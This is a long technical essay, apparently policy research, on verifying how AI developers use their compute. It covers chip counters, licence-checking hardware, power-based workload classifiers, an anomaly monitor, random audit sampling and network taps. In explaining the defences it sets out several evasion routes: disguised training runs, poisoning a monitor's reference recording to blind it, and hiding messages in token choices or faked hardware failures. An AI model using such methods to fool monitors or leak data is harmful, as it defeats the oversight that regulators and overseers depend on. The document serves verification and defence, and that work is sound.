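Larsen and Dean estimate that more robust auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. VCAD is still a proposal, so nobody has tested this figure in a real audit. They also say in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

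If the 6% is a share of all compute, it is large compared with the caps an auditor would have to check. The developer in the first section declared 37.5% of its compute as capabilities research under a cap of 40%. Adding 6 points gives 43.5%, so the auditor could not confirm that it complied. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15%, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. To show that it met that cap, a company would have to declare less than 9%.

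### What a meter on the chip could add

A software log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. Hardware operating below that program could separately measure how much work each chip did.

An auditor could compare the number of tokens processed with the chip-hours logged. Generating or reading one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10²⁰ operations for a billion tokens. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, the job would take about 140 chip-hours. If the developer logged 500, the chips may have run inefficiently, which is common when a model generates text, or they may have been running a second job in the spare capacity. A trustworthy count of operations would distinguish the two cases, because a second job would add to the count.

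Existing chips have *performance counters*, which count events such as instructions executed and data moved. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. A developer could start collecting these readings now, which would help catch honest mistakes, such as a rack listed as idle that was busy all weekend.

Usage counters are much weaker against a developer that wants to cheat. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log, and anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. When AI is used internally, the developer has that control. Running the measuring software inside a trusted execution environment would help, but the paper notes that researchers have repeatedly broken both Intel's and AMD's.

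A better counter would only go up, and the chip would sign each reading with its own key. If the developer withheld a reading, the next one would still include the work. The developer could hide the work permanently only by keeping the chip from ever reporting again, and an auditor with a full list of chips would notice that one was missing.

A second design spreads many small *licence-checking blocks* across the chip. Each block generates a random number and waits for a licence containing that number and signed by the regulator. The licence grants a fixed amount of use, after which the block disables its part of the chip until a new licence arrives. Anyone trying to run the chip without a licence would have to defeat many blocks.

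Licensing chip-hours measures use by rationing it. A regulator that had issued licences for ten million chip-hours would know that the chips had run for no more than that, including any in a building the developer never declared. The regulator could also refuse to renew a licence until the developer had accounted for the previous week. Withholding licences from chips listed as idle would confirm that they were idle, although spares that must take over within seconds would still need licences. However, the on-chip blocks that enforce the licences could not distinguish a training run from a customer's question, and they would have to be part of the chip's design from the start.

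The third design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), adds a *guarantee processor* next to the AI chip and puts both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which runs software that outsiders can inspect. It could hash incoming weights, record which program the chip receives, and calculate the number of operations from that program. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, for example, takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 × 10¹², operations. The processor could also block traffic that breaks a rule.

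With FlexHEG, the developer could still start the second virtual machine that defeated attestation in the previous section, but its data would pass through the same guarantee processor as everything else. However, the processor would have to keep up with some of the fastest connections in computing, and it would need the keys to any encrypted traffic between the chip and the virtual machine. FlexHEG is also the most ambitious of the three designs because it needs new hardware, an enclosure and software that both sides accept.

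Signed counters and a good log might be enough to verify a share claim, which mainly requires a reliable total. Verifying the date and approved-models claims requires knowing which weights were on the chip, and only FlexHEG collects that directly. None of these three tools can show why someone ran a job.

### Adding up operations without counting them twice

Large jobs run on thousands of chips, but each operation runs on only one. An auditor can therefore add up the counts from all the chips, provided that each piece of work appears in only one record.

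The VCAD log makes it easy to break this rule by accident. An internal agent launches an experiment, and both have entries that point to each other. If the agent's entry included the experiment's chip-hours, the total would contain them twice. The links should therefore carry no hours, and every interval on every chip should belong to one job. (Where two jobs share a chip, the record has to divide the count between them.)

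Signed counters can reveal work missing from the usage logs. Each record would give the chip's identity, the job, and the counter's value at the start and end. The starting value should equal the ending value in that chip's previous record. If a chip finishes one job at 700 units and starts the next at 760, it did 60 units of work that nobody logged.

Counting the operations behind a particular model is harder, because models build on earlier models. Suppose a model has already taken 10²³ operations to train, and 1,000 chips load it and perform another 10²⁰ each. The new work comes to 10²³ operations, so the correct total is 2 × 10²³. If each chip instead reported the earlier operations plus its own, the sum would be about 10²⁶, or 500 times too high. A correct count includes the earlier operations once and adds only the new operations from each chip.

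Developers also train several versions from one starting point and sometimes merge them. Adding the versions' totals would then count the training of the shared starting point more than once. It is safer to attach to each model a list of the signed records of its training. When two versions merge, the auditor combines their lists, removes duplicates and adds up the rest.

Chips often repeat a calculation during training because storing the first result would take too much memory. Accounting for the chips' time has to include these repeats, but a legal threshold for training might leave them out, so the rule would have to specify whether they count.

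### How small the remainder has to be

Whatever the method, some computing power will remain unexplained. The time a developer would need to complete a hidden job on it is

time = C ÷ (u × N × p × e)

where C is the number of operations the job needs, u the unexplained share of the fleet, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each and e the fraction of that speed the job achieves. With 1% of 10,000 GPUs unexplained, this gives the 116 days for 10²⁴ operations in Gloria Z's example from the previous section. The table uses the same peak speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, but assumes that jobs achieve 40% of it:

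| Unexplained chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1% of 10,000) | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 (1% of 100,000) | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 6,000 (6% of 100,000) | 5 days | 48 days | 16 months |

Newer chips are faster than the one assumed here, so the real times could be shorter.

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of them set new performance benchmarks. Some needed considerably fewer operations, and the figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN points out. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations could be trained secretly on the 6,000 unexplained chips in about five months, whereas even a 6% error would leave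 little room for one that took far more than 10²⁶.

In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly warns that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such plan, Plan A, would let developers share algorithmic advances openly, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner.

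Nesov replies more cautiously that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the released models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. That is a fair reading of "most". If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods make each operation about three times as effective, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. But on these numbers, the same methods would also cut the time needed to match it on 6,000 hidden chips from about four years to 16 months.

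A developer hiding work from an auditor also has an advantage over a secret project elsewhere, because it already has a frontier model to improve. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan used this comparison to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, can add. Hidden reinforcement learning might need much less compute than a full training run, so the times in the table may be too reassuring.

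Running a model takes even less compute. Nesov guesses that some of the Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each token, which would mean roughly 9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 100 hidden chips (0.1% of a 100,000-chip fleet) could process about 11,000 tokens a second, or nearly a billion a day. That could be enough to run a sizeable group of coding agents.

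## Workload classification: telling training, customer service and internal research apart

An auditor could learn from a trustworthy counter how much work a chip did, but a hidden training run and heavy customer traffic could produce the same total. *Workload classification* tries to tell such jobs apart by their side effects, such as the power a chip draws. The auditor doesn't have to see the model, the data or the code, so the method exposes few trade secrets. In 2026 researchers got good at separating training from inference this way, at least on small test systems. Internal use is harder to identify because it includes both training and inference, and because much of it looks exactly like serving customers.

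### What training and inference look like from outside

In each step of training, a model makes a prediction (the *forward pass*), and the chips then calculate how to change every parameter to improve that prediction (the *backward pass*). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so training uses extra energy that a developer cannot avoid.

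The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls in a cycle. Thousands of chips compute at high power, drop to lower power while they exchange results, and then start the next step together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of roughly one second, which should be visible on the power meter of a whole data centre. Each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so an overheated GPU or a congested network link lengthens the cycle, but the chips stay synchronised.

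Inference has two phases. In *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can fetch parameters from memory. A busy service handles many requests together, and requests join and leave at every step, so its power use rises and falls without a regular pattern.

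Network traffic differs too. During training, chips send each other *gradients*, the calculated adjustments to the parameters, which can take up as much space as the model itself, whereas a chatbot outputs only text. The mix of instructions is another clue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions the share of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A high share suggests AI work rather than, say, a database, but it is less useful for identifying the kind of AI work, because training and inference both consist largely of these operations.

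To build a classifier, researchers record many jobs whose type they know, cut the recordings into windows of a few seconds, and reduce each window to a set of numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it repeats. Most of the studies here use a *random forest*, which builds hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and takes their most common answer. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees and uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the server.

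### From cooperative users to disguised training

In an earlier result, classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, according to Ansari. The Supercloud's users had no reason to disguise their jobs, and as of April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against people who did.

Rahman and Tajdari published one two months later. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models and spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. It reached 98.2% accuracy overall. On a family of disguises left out of its training data, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% once they included disguises designed by studying the classifier. Its accuracy on the most difficult disguises was only 43–87%.

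The classifier also mistook about 3% of the other jobs for training. If that rate held for a fleet of 100,000 chips that only served customers, about 3,000 chips would appear to be training. That is more than the roughly 2,500 chips that the share claim in the first section could leave unexplained. A regulator could lower this error rate by requiring stronger evidence before classifying a job as training, but would then miss more real training.

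A developer could forge these readings as easily as the performance counters, and Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that some hardware mechanism prevents this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid that assumption by attaching the auditor's own probe to the GPU's power supply. The probe measures only current, about ten million times a second. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy on model families absent from its training data. One method of disguising workloads cut detection to 48–88%, but adding a second test restored it to at least 98%.

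An auditor may not be able to put a probe on every GPU, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulated power data to test whether a single meter for a whole facility could detect training. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Only one of eight disguises worked well. It could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

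That would be a strong deterrent if it held in a real data centre, which nobody has tested. But it would mainly deter a single large run. The simulated data centre always had eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which shared a tenth of the AI hardware's peak power. The detector had to ignore these jobs to find the large run, yet a company's research cluster may run almost nothing else.

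### A monitor that learns only the permitted work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, and it may not recognise a disguise missing from those examples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses an alternative in which inspectors get temporary access to the developer's machines, record the signals of permitted jobs, and later treat anything that looks different as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a November test of this approach on real hardware.

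The experiment used one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, running a small language model with 168 million parameters. A Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current, measured the GPU's supply current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training, serving the model or doing work unrelated to AI. Kimpson disguised some of the training, using five methods that changed how it used the chip or mixed it with permitted inference.

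Kimpson's program cut the recordings into five-second windows and described the shape of the signal in each with 25 numbers. It then fitted an *isolation forest* to windows of permitted work only (prefill, decode and idle time). An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits and get higher scores. Kimpson then scored a second recording of permitted work and set the threshold for flagging a window as unusual so that 95% of that recording's windows fell below it.

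The model was built without any examples of training workloads, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including under all five disguises. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor over a separate day of recordings. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

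The detection result is impressive, but the false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came during that time. The GPU was serving for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms then, but with so little data the true rate during serving could be as high as about six an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.35 hours, an auditor with a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips would receive about 12,000 false alarms an hour.

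Permitted and hidden work also had similar scores. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training scored between 0.66 and 0.71, with the threshold at 0.629. Kimpson did not adapt any of the disguises to this detector, and a developer with months to experiment could probably find better ones.

Still, the comparison with ordinary classifiers favours the new approach. Kimpson applied two published classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted to their own recordings. The basic version completely missed the disguised run that was hardest to detect. The version strengthened against disguises caught it, but also labelled every window of prefill as training. An auditor who brought in either classifier from elsewhere could not have known which mistake to expect.

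### When the reference recording is wrong

Workload classification depends on recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the developer's own chips. Kimpson tested what happens when these recordings are incomplete or corrupt.

If both recordings omit a permitted job, the failure is obvious. When the recordings contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so inspectors would notice within minutes and make a new recording.

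A developer could disable the monitor without inspectors noticing by secretly training a model while they make the second recording, which sets the threshold. Training gets high scores, so its presence raises the threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work cut detection of the hardest disguised run from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so from the outside it seemed to be working. Putting training into the first recording also prevented detection, because the monitor then learned training as part of normal work.

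The same thing can happen by accident. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first recording but kept it in the second, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This exposed the accidental failure at once, but it would have missed the corrupted threshold, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that is about as well disguised as anything the developer might run, and inspectors have to be sure that nothing else is on the chip while they record. They also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days.

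An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor reacted just as strongly to work that had nothing to do with AI, and to a training run that discarded every update, so the model never changed. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

Workload monitoring suits a cluster that does only a few kinds of work. If a developer declares that 10,000 chips only serve two approved models, inspectors can record those models running for a few days and then investigate any activity that doesn't match. On a research cluster, where staff and agents invent new experiments every day, a list of permitted jobs would soon be out of date. An auditor could use the monitor to rule out training on the serving clusters and spend most of their time on the research ones. This would help, but it would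 not reveal who was using the models on the serving clusters.

### The same computation for customers and staff

Suppose a model receives two requests to fix a bug, one from a customer and one from an employee working on the company's training software. The same model handles both, running the same code on the same type of chip, and the service may even process them in one batch, so that a single power reading covers both. The requests differ in who sent them and how the answers will be used, which a more precise sensor would not detect.

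Internal research and customer workloads may differ somewhat on average. Research agents that work through the night might send longer prompts and pause less often than people chatting. But customers run coding agents too, so this pattern would be weak evidence of internal research.

Some proposed limits depend on telling inference for customers apart from inference for internal research. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A regulator could enforce the pause by requiring a minimum amount of external inference. Power readings might show that all of a company's chips were running inference, but they would look the same if half of those chips were running the company's own research agents.

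The auditor therefore needs account records that show which key or login sent each request. The usage log that Dean and Larsen propose would contain these records. However, a key only identifies an account, and a research team could use one that appears to belong to a customer. Payments provide a partial check, since real customers usually pay for what they use. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has billing records, which Ansari considers ready to use for monitoring. These would confirm how many chip-hours the developer bought, but not which of its users used them. If the developer owns the data centre, no outside provider keeps such records.

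Even account records are not enough to verify the rule that nobody may use a new model before a set date, because the same employee might test the model in the morning and work with it in the afternoon. Transcripts would often show which the employee was doing, though they raise privacy problems. A question from a standard benchmark is probably a test, but a request to repair the company's data-loading software could be either, since good tests of coding agents use realistic problems. The auditor would then have to find out whether anyone added the repair to the company's real code.

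### Inference that trains a model

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model first attempts tasks, which is inference, and the attempts are scored. A training step then makes the successful behaviour more likely. A developer can generate these scored attempts, called *rollouts*, on one group of chips and update the model on another. The first group's power use would look much like that of a cluster serving customers.

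Dean and Larsen count rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the work of coding agents. Rollouts are inference computationally, but this category groups training a new model with testing an old one. Only the log's field for output that feeds into training distinguishes the two.

AI development involves running models for more than rollouts. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use significant amounts of compute for reasoning training, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Each of these can involve running a finished model on a large scale, which even a perfect detector of training would miss.

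Network traffic might partly reveal what kind of workload is running. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about *interconnect bandwidth limits*, which would let a group of perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still send and receive text, but gradients would take too long to transfer. The limit should also hinder reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate rollouts need fresh weights as the model improves.

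As a rough estimate, if each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes up four bytes, the group outputs about half a megabyte a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so sending new weights through a connection sized for the text would take about 23 days. A real connection would need spare capacity, and a developer might find ways to shrink the updates, but the gap is large enough to allow for both.

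The limit doesn't restrict synthetic data generation or internal coding agents, because a model can write training material or code for months without changing, and send it out as ordinary text.

Signals can therefore settle some distinctions, but others require records that only the company has:

| Distinction | What physical signals show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run or serving | Usually enough | Reference recordings that inspectors witnessed |
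| Customer's request or employee's | Almost nothing | Account and billing records |
| Testing a new model or using it | Almost nothing | Transcripts, and what happened to the output |
| Rollouts or serving | Perhaps regular deliveries of new weights | Records of where the output goes |
| Capabilities research or safety research | Almost nothing | Code, datasets and the purpose of the project |

An auditor with all of these records would have nearly as much access as an insider. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to embed will have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That access could cover most of the table. The power meter would also matter less, since the evaluators would use it mainly to check that the records were complete.

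### What counts as capabilities research

An auditor who can read every line of code still needs a rule for deciding which jobs count towards a cap on capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition under which cutting the compute for capabilities activities would slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or rearrange their work to get around the limit. They also want the definition to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

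Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all of this. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies put the rest of their compute into safety and leaves room for serving outsiders, which spreads both the power of the models and information about what they can do. Their definition therefore leaves out some "narrow safety" work and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping one or both exceptions if these prove too hard to judge.

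They do not expect the definition to track exactly which activities improve AI. Where it has to be wrong, they would much rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's rule leans the same way. It counts anything that improves capabilities, including generating or filtering data and any internal inference that supports such work.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for a cap on compute, since such activities hardly affect the total, but it means that a good idea from a conversation doesn't count toward the cap until somebody tests it. METR found that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is a reason to worry about how much progress such a cap would not limit.

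Cases that are difficult to classify are common. Kaplan notes that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to be honest and harmless as well as to write code. A single run could include both kinds of task, with both updating the same weights. An auditor could divide the chip-hours by task, but some tasks would fit both categories, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole run would count as capabilities research.

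Evaluations are also hard to classify. To judge how dangerous a model is, a company may test whether it can carry out AI research by itself, but the training team can use the same results to find the model's weaknesses. The code and transcripts are identical in both cases. The classification depends on who receives the results, and a company can hardly promise that its training team will never hear about them.

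Product work is harder to separate from internal research when the product is a coding agent. Improvements that customers pay for will also help the company's own researchers, who may be among the agent's heaviest users.

One option is to classify research by its aim. The forum discussion *Defining alignment research* includes a suggestion to define alignment research as research whose goals are primarily about making AIs aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. This is a poor rule for an auditor, though it may be a sensible way for researchers to think about their own work. Goals are hard to check, and a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to describe its goals as safety.

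The preference for false positives therefore seems right, but it could lead developers to cut safety research. The developer from the first section declares 37.5% of its compute as capabilities research under a cap of 40%. If it also uses 4% for safety experiments, and the auditor counts these as capabilities research because they improve its models too, the total rises to 41.5% and the developer has to cut something. It may well cut the safety experiments, since the other research brings in more money.

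How much this matters depends on how often safety work also advances capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing a share to safety before anyone knows how well the safety technology will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. An exemption for safety research is therefore most valuable when the work advances safety without also advancing capability, which an auditor has to judge from the code and the data. That judgement is meaningful only if the auditor reads the code that the chips actually ran.

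## Checking the logs: network taps, re-execution and cryptographic proofs

An auditor can't read every prompt, response and program that an AI developer produces, but can test a small random sample thoroughly. For this to work, the developer has to commit to all its records before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. The auditor also needs to compare each chosen record with what the chips computed. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, can supply the commitments. To check the computation, someone can run the sampled job again or ask the developer for a mathematical proof.

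### One internal request, from capture to verdict

Dean and Larsen's example log has an entry for internal inference, in which someone with an internal key ran 6.2 million tokens through a model called m6-preview. Suppose one request behind this entry came from a coding agent working on the company's data-loading software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, describes a system that could check that request. One of the draft's sample rules would require approval before any deployment, "including internal-only deployment".

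The request reaches the model's servers through a cable with a tap on it. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hash, and later does the same with the response. From then on the developer can't replace either text. The developer keeps both texts and everything else needed to repeat the job. The tap is too simple to recognise where one file ends and the next begins, so the developer also supplies a *manifest*, which lists the hashes that belong to each request. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a false entry won't match the reassembled traffic.

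Some weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and one of them belongs to the agent's request. The developer loads the matching text into a sealed facility, a set of computers with no outside connection except a controlled channel for results. The facility hashes the text to confirm it is what the tap recorded. It also hashes the weights of m6-preview and checks them against the hash the developer registered for that model. Then it runs the request again and compares the new response with the recorded one.

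If the two match, the facility can then check the request against the rules. For example, an agreed program could read the transcript and, in clear cases, classify it as testing or ordinary work. The facility then releases a short answer, such as pass or fail, in a format both sides settled in advance, and wipes its memory. The verifier never reads the request, although the hashes still show when the cluster was busy.

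A failed check does not prove that the developer cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit and the checking software can have bugs. The draft proposes that both sides find the common false alarms before the system goes live, and agree on an investigation process in which the developer discloses more at each stage until both sides can tell an error from a violation.

### How many records to check

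If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* of them are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 samples catch misreporting of 0.1% of records with about 96% probability. That sample size is enough whether there are a million records or a billion.

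The number of samples needed depends heavily on how small a violation the verifier wants to find:

| False share of the records | Comparable violation | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | The margin in the first section's share claim | About 120 |
| 0.1% | 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.05% | A team using a new model early on 50 chips | About 6,000 |
| 0.0001% | One request in a million | About 3 million |

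Sampling works very well for checking a cap on a share of compute. It can also show that no team has been working steadily with a forbidden model, particularly if the audits continue. A weekly audit of 3,200 records would have an 80% chance of catching the 50-chip team in the first week and a more than 99% chance within four weeks. *A system overview* relies on this when it assumes a "covert" adversary, one that cheats only if the gain exceeds the loss from being caught multiplied by the probability of being caught. Sampling can't rule out that someone sent the new model a single request.

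The formula depends on several assumptions that a developer could try to break. The first is that the records to be checked are selected at random after the commitment. If the developer could predict which records would be selected, it would keep only those clean.

The second assumption is that every false record fails when someone checks it. If re-runs exposed only half of the false records, the 96% in Cankaya and colleagues' example would fall to 80%.

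Sampling also has to account for how much compute each record represents. A developer could put one huge experiment into a single record out of a million, and 3,200 random draws would almost certainly miss it. The auditor can prevent this by drawing records in proportion to their chip-hours, but the chip-hours come from the developer's log, and a dishonest developer would understate them for the records it wanted to hide. Signed counters on the chips would help, and so would the re-run, which shows roughly how long the job takes on the same hardware.

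Finally, the verifier can sample only work that has been recorded. If an agent's traffic never crosses a tap, it can't be selected, however many samples the verifier draws.

An audit can also fail honest records. If one honest record in 10,000 failed its re-run, an audit of 3,200 records would have a 27% chance of at least one false failure. That would be tolerable with a good procedure for investigating failures, but honest records could easily fail much more often, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

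### Why a re-run may not match

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. The random choices come from a starting value called a *seed*, so a re-run with the same seed repeats them.

The rest comes from rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a chip that keeps three significant figures might need to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add in a different order when it processes a different number of requests at once, or when the developer spreads the model over a different number of chips.

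The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the response when two tokens are almost equally likely. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can change the rest of the response. A checker can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded response into the model and checking whether each token was a reasonable choice given the ones before it.

The verifier then has to decide how much difference between the original and repeated results to accept. One way is to repeat honest jobs on different machines, measure how much the results vary, and set a limit that honest work almost never exceeds. A tight limit causes false alarms, but a loose one leaves the developer some choice over the output, which can be used to hide a message. Where two tokens would both pass the check, the developer can choose the first to signal a 0 or the second to signal a 1.

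Cankaya and colleagues estimate the size of this channel from a 2025 method by Rinberg and colleagues, which uses synchronised seeds. With the limit set for a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the method left at most 0.5% of a token's theoretical capacity open to leaks on one open model with 30 billion parameters, or about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, where every GPU is busy and the developer controls every output, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

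Internal research could leak in much smaller amounts. Reporting whether a training method worked takes one bit, and the same cluster could hide a ten-kilobyte code change (80,000 bits) in two milliseconds of output.

The best remedy would be to remove the variation. Cankaya and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that inference already repeats bit for bit if the hardware, the low-level software and the number of requests in a batch stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes a frontier model's results independent of the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. A developer that logged its seeds, software versions and chip arrangement could then expect an exact match, and the verifier could treat any difference as a failure.

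That seems feasible for a coding agent that thousands of employees use, since the developer runs one stable version at a time. It is harder on a research cluster, where staff rewrite the low-level software as part of their work, so the developer would have to keep every old version working.

Tolerances also affect the approved-models claim, because a lightly fine-tuned copy of an approved model gives nearly the same answers and might pass as the original. *A system overview* suggests also recording some of the model's intermediate calculations, since a copy with slightly different weights is less likely to match those too.

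### Where the taps have to sit

Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap, the *Secure Gateway Device*, for the edge of a data centre, where its network meets the outside world. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so that it can hash readable text. (If a company also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted data and the developer keeps the keys.)

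The device also has to stop the developer from hiding results in traffic that looks ordinary. Packet headers contain partly arbitrary values, such as port numbers, that could carry a message, so the device overwrites them with random values that both sides helped to generate. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's components, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. It still needs testing on real equipment.

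The developer could still leak data by faking a hardware failure in the middle of a response, since the choice of where to stop conveys up to 13 bits. With 200,000 GPUs, about 96 failures a day are normal, and faking that many would leak roughly one kilobit a day. Smuggling out the ten-kilobyte code change this way would take about two months.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that the traffic comes from a company serving outside customers. The tap then only has to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the building, which makes that work useless even if the tap doesn't detect it. They put no limit on what can be smuggled in, because prompts are free text and nobody can say what a prompt should contain.

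This logic fails for internal use, because the results are useful inside the building. Suppose an agent runs on an ordinary server next to the GPUs, reads the company's code from local storage, and sends its requests to a model in the same building. It improves the training software, and the next training run there uses the improvement. Nothing has to cross the edge except, months later, the answers that a better model gives to customers. Those answers won't match a re-run on the approved weights, which exposes a violation if the rules forbid new models. But if the rules allow research up to a cap, the new model is legitimate, and checks at the edge can't detect the hidden work that went into it.

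An edge tap would still capture some internal use. Cankaya and colleagues count the company's own network sites elsewhere as outside, so a request from an employee's laptop in an office would cross the tap in the same way as a customer's. To capture the agent in the example, the verifier would have to move the taps inwards:

| Position of the taps | Internal use they capture | Internal use they miss |
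|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests from offices and other sites | Agents in the same building as the model |
| Links into each group of AI chips | Requests from agents on ordinary servers in the building | Agents on processors inside the group |
| Links between servers in a group | Training, and models spread over several servers | Models that fit in one server |

The second position looks like the best compromise for internal use. The verifier would treat the company's ordinary servers as part of the outside world, and the taps would record a hash of every request from an internal agent. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps could sit at any level between the edge and the chips, as long as the chips have no other connection. They also expect to divide the device's work among many smaller units, perhaps one for each group of a few thousand chips, so the change would affect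 the wiring more than the concept.

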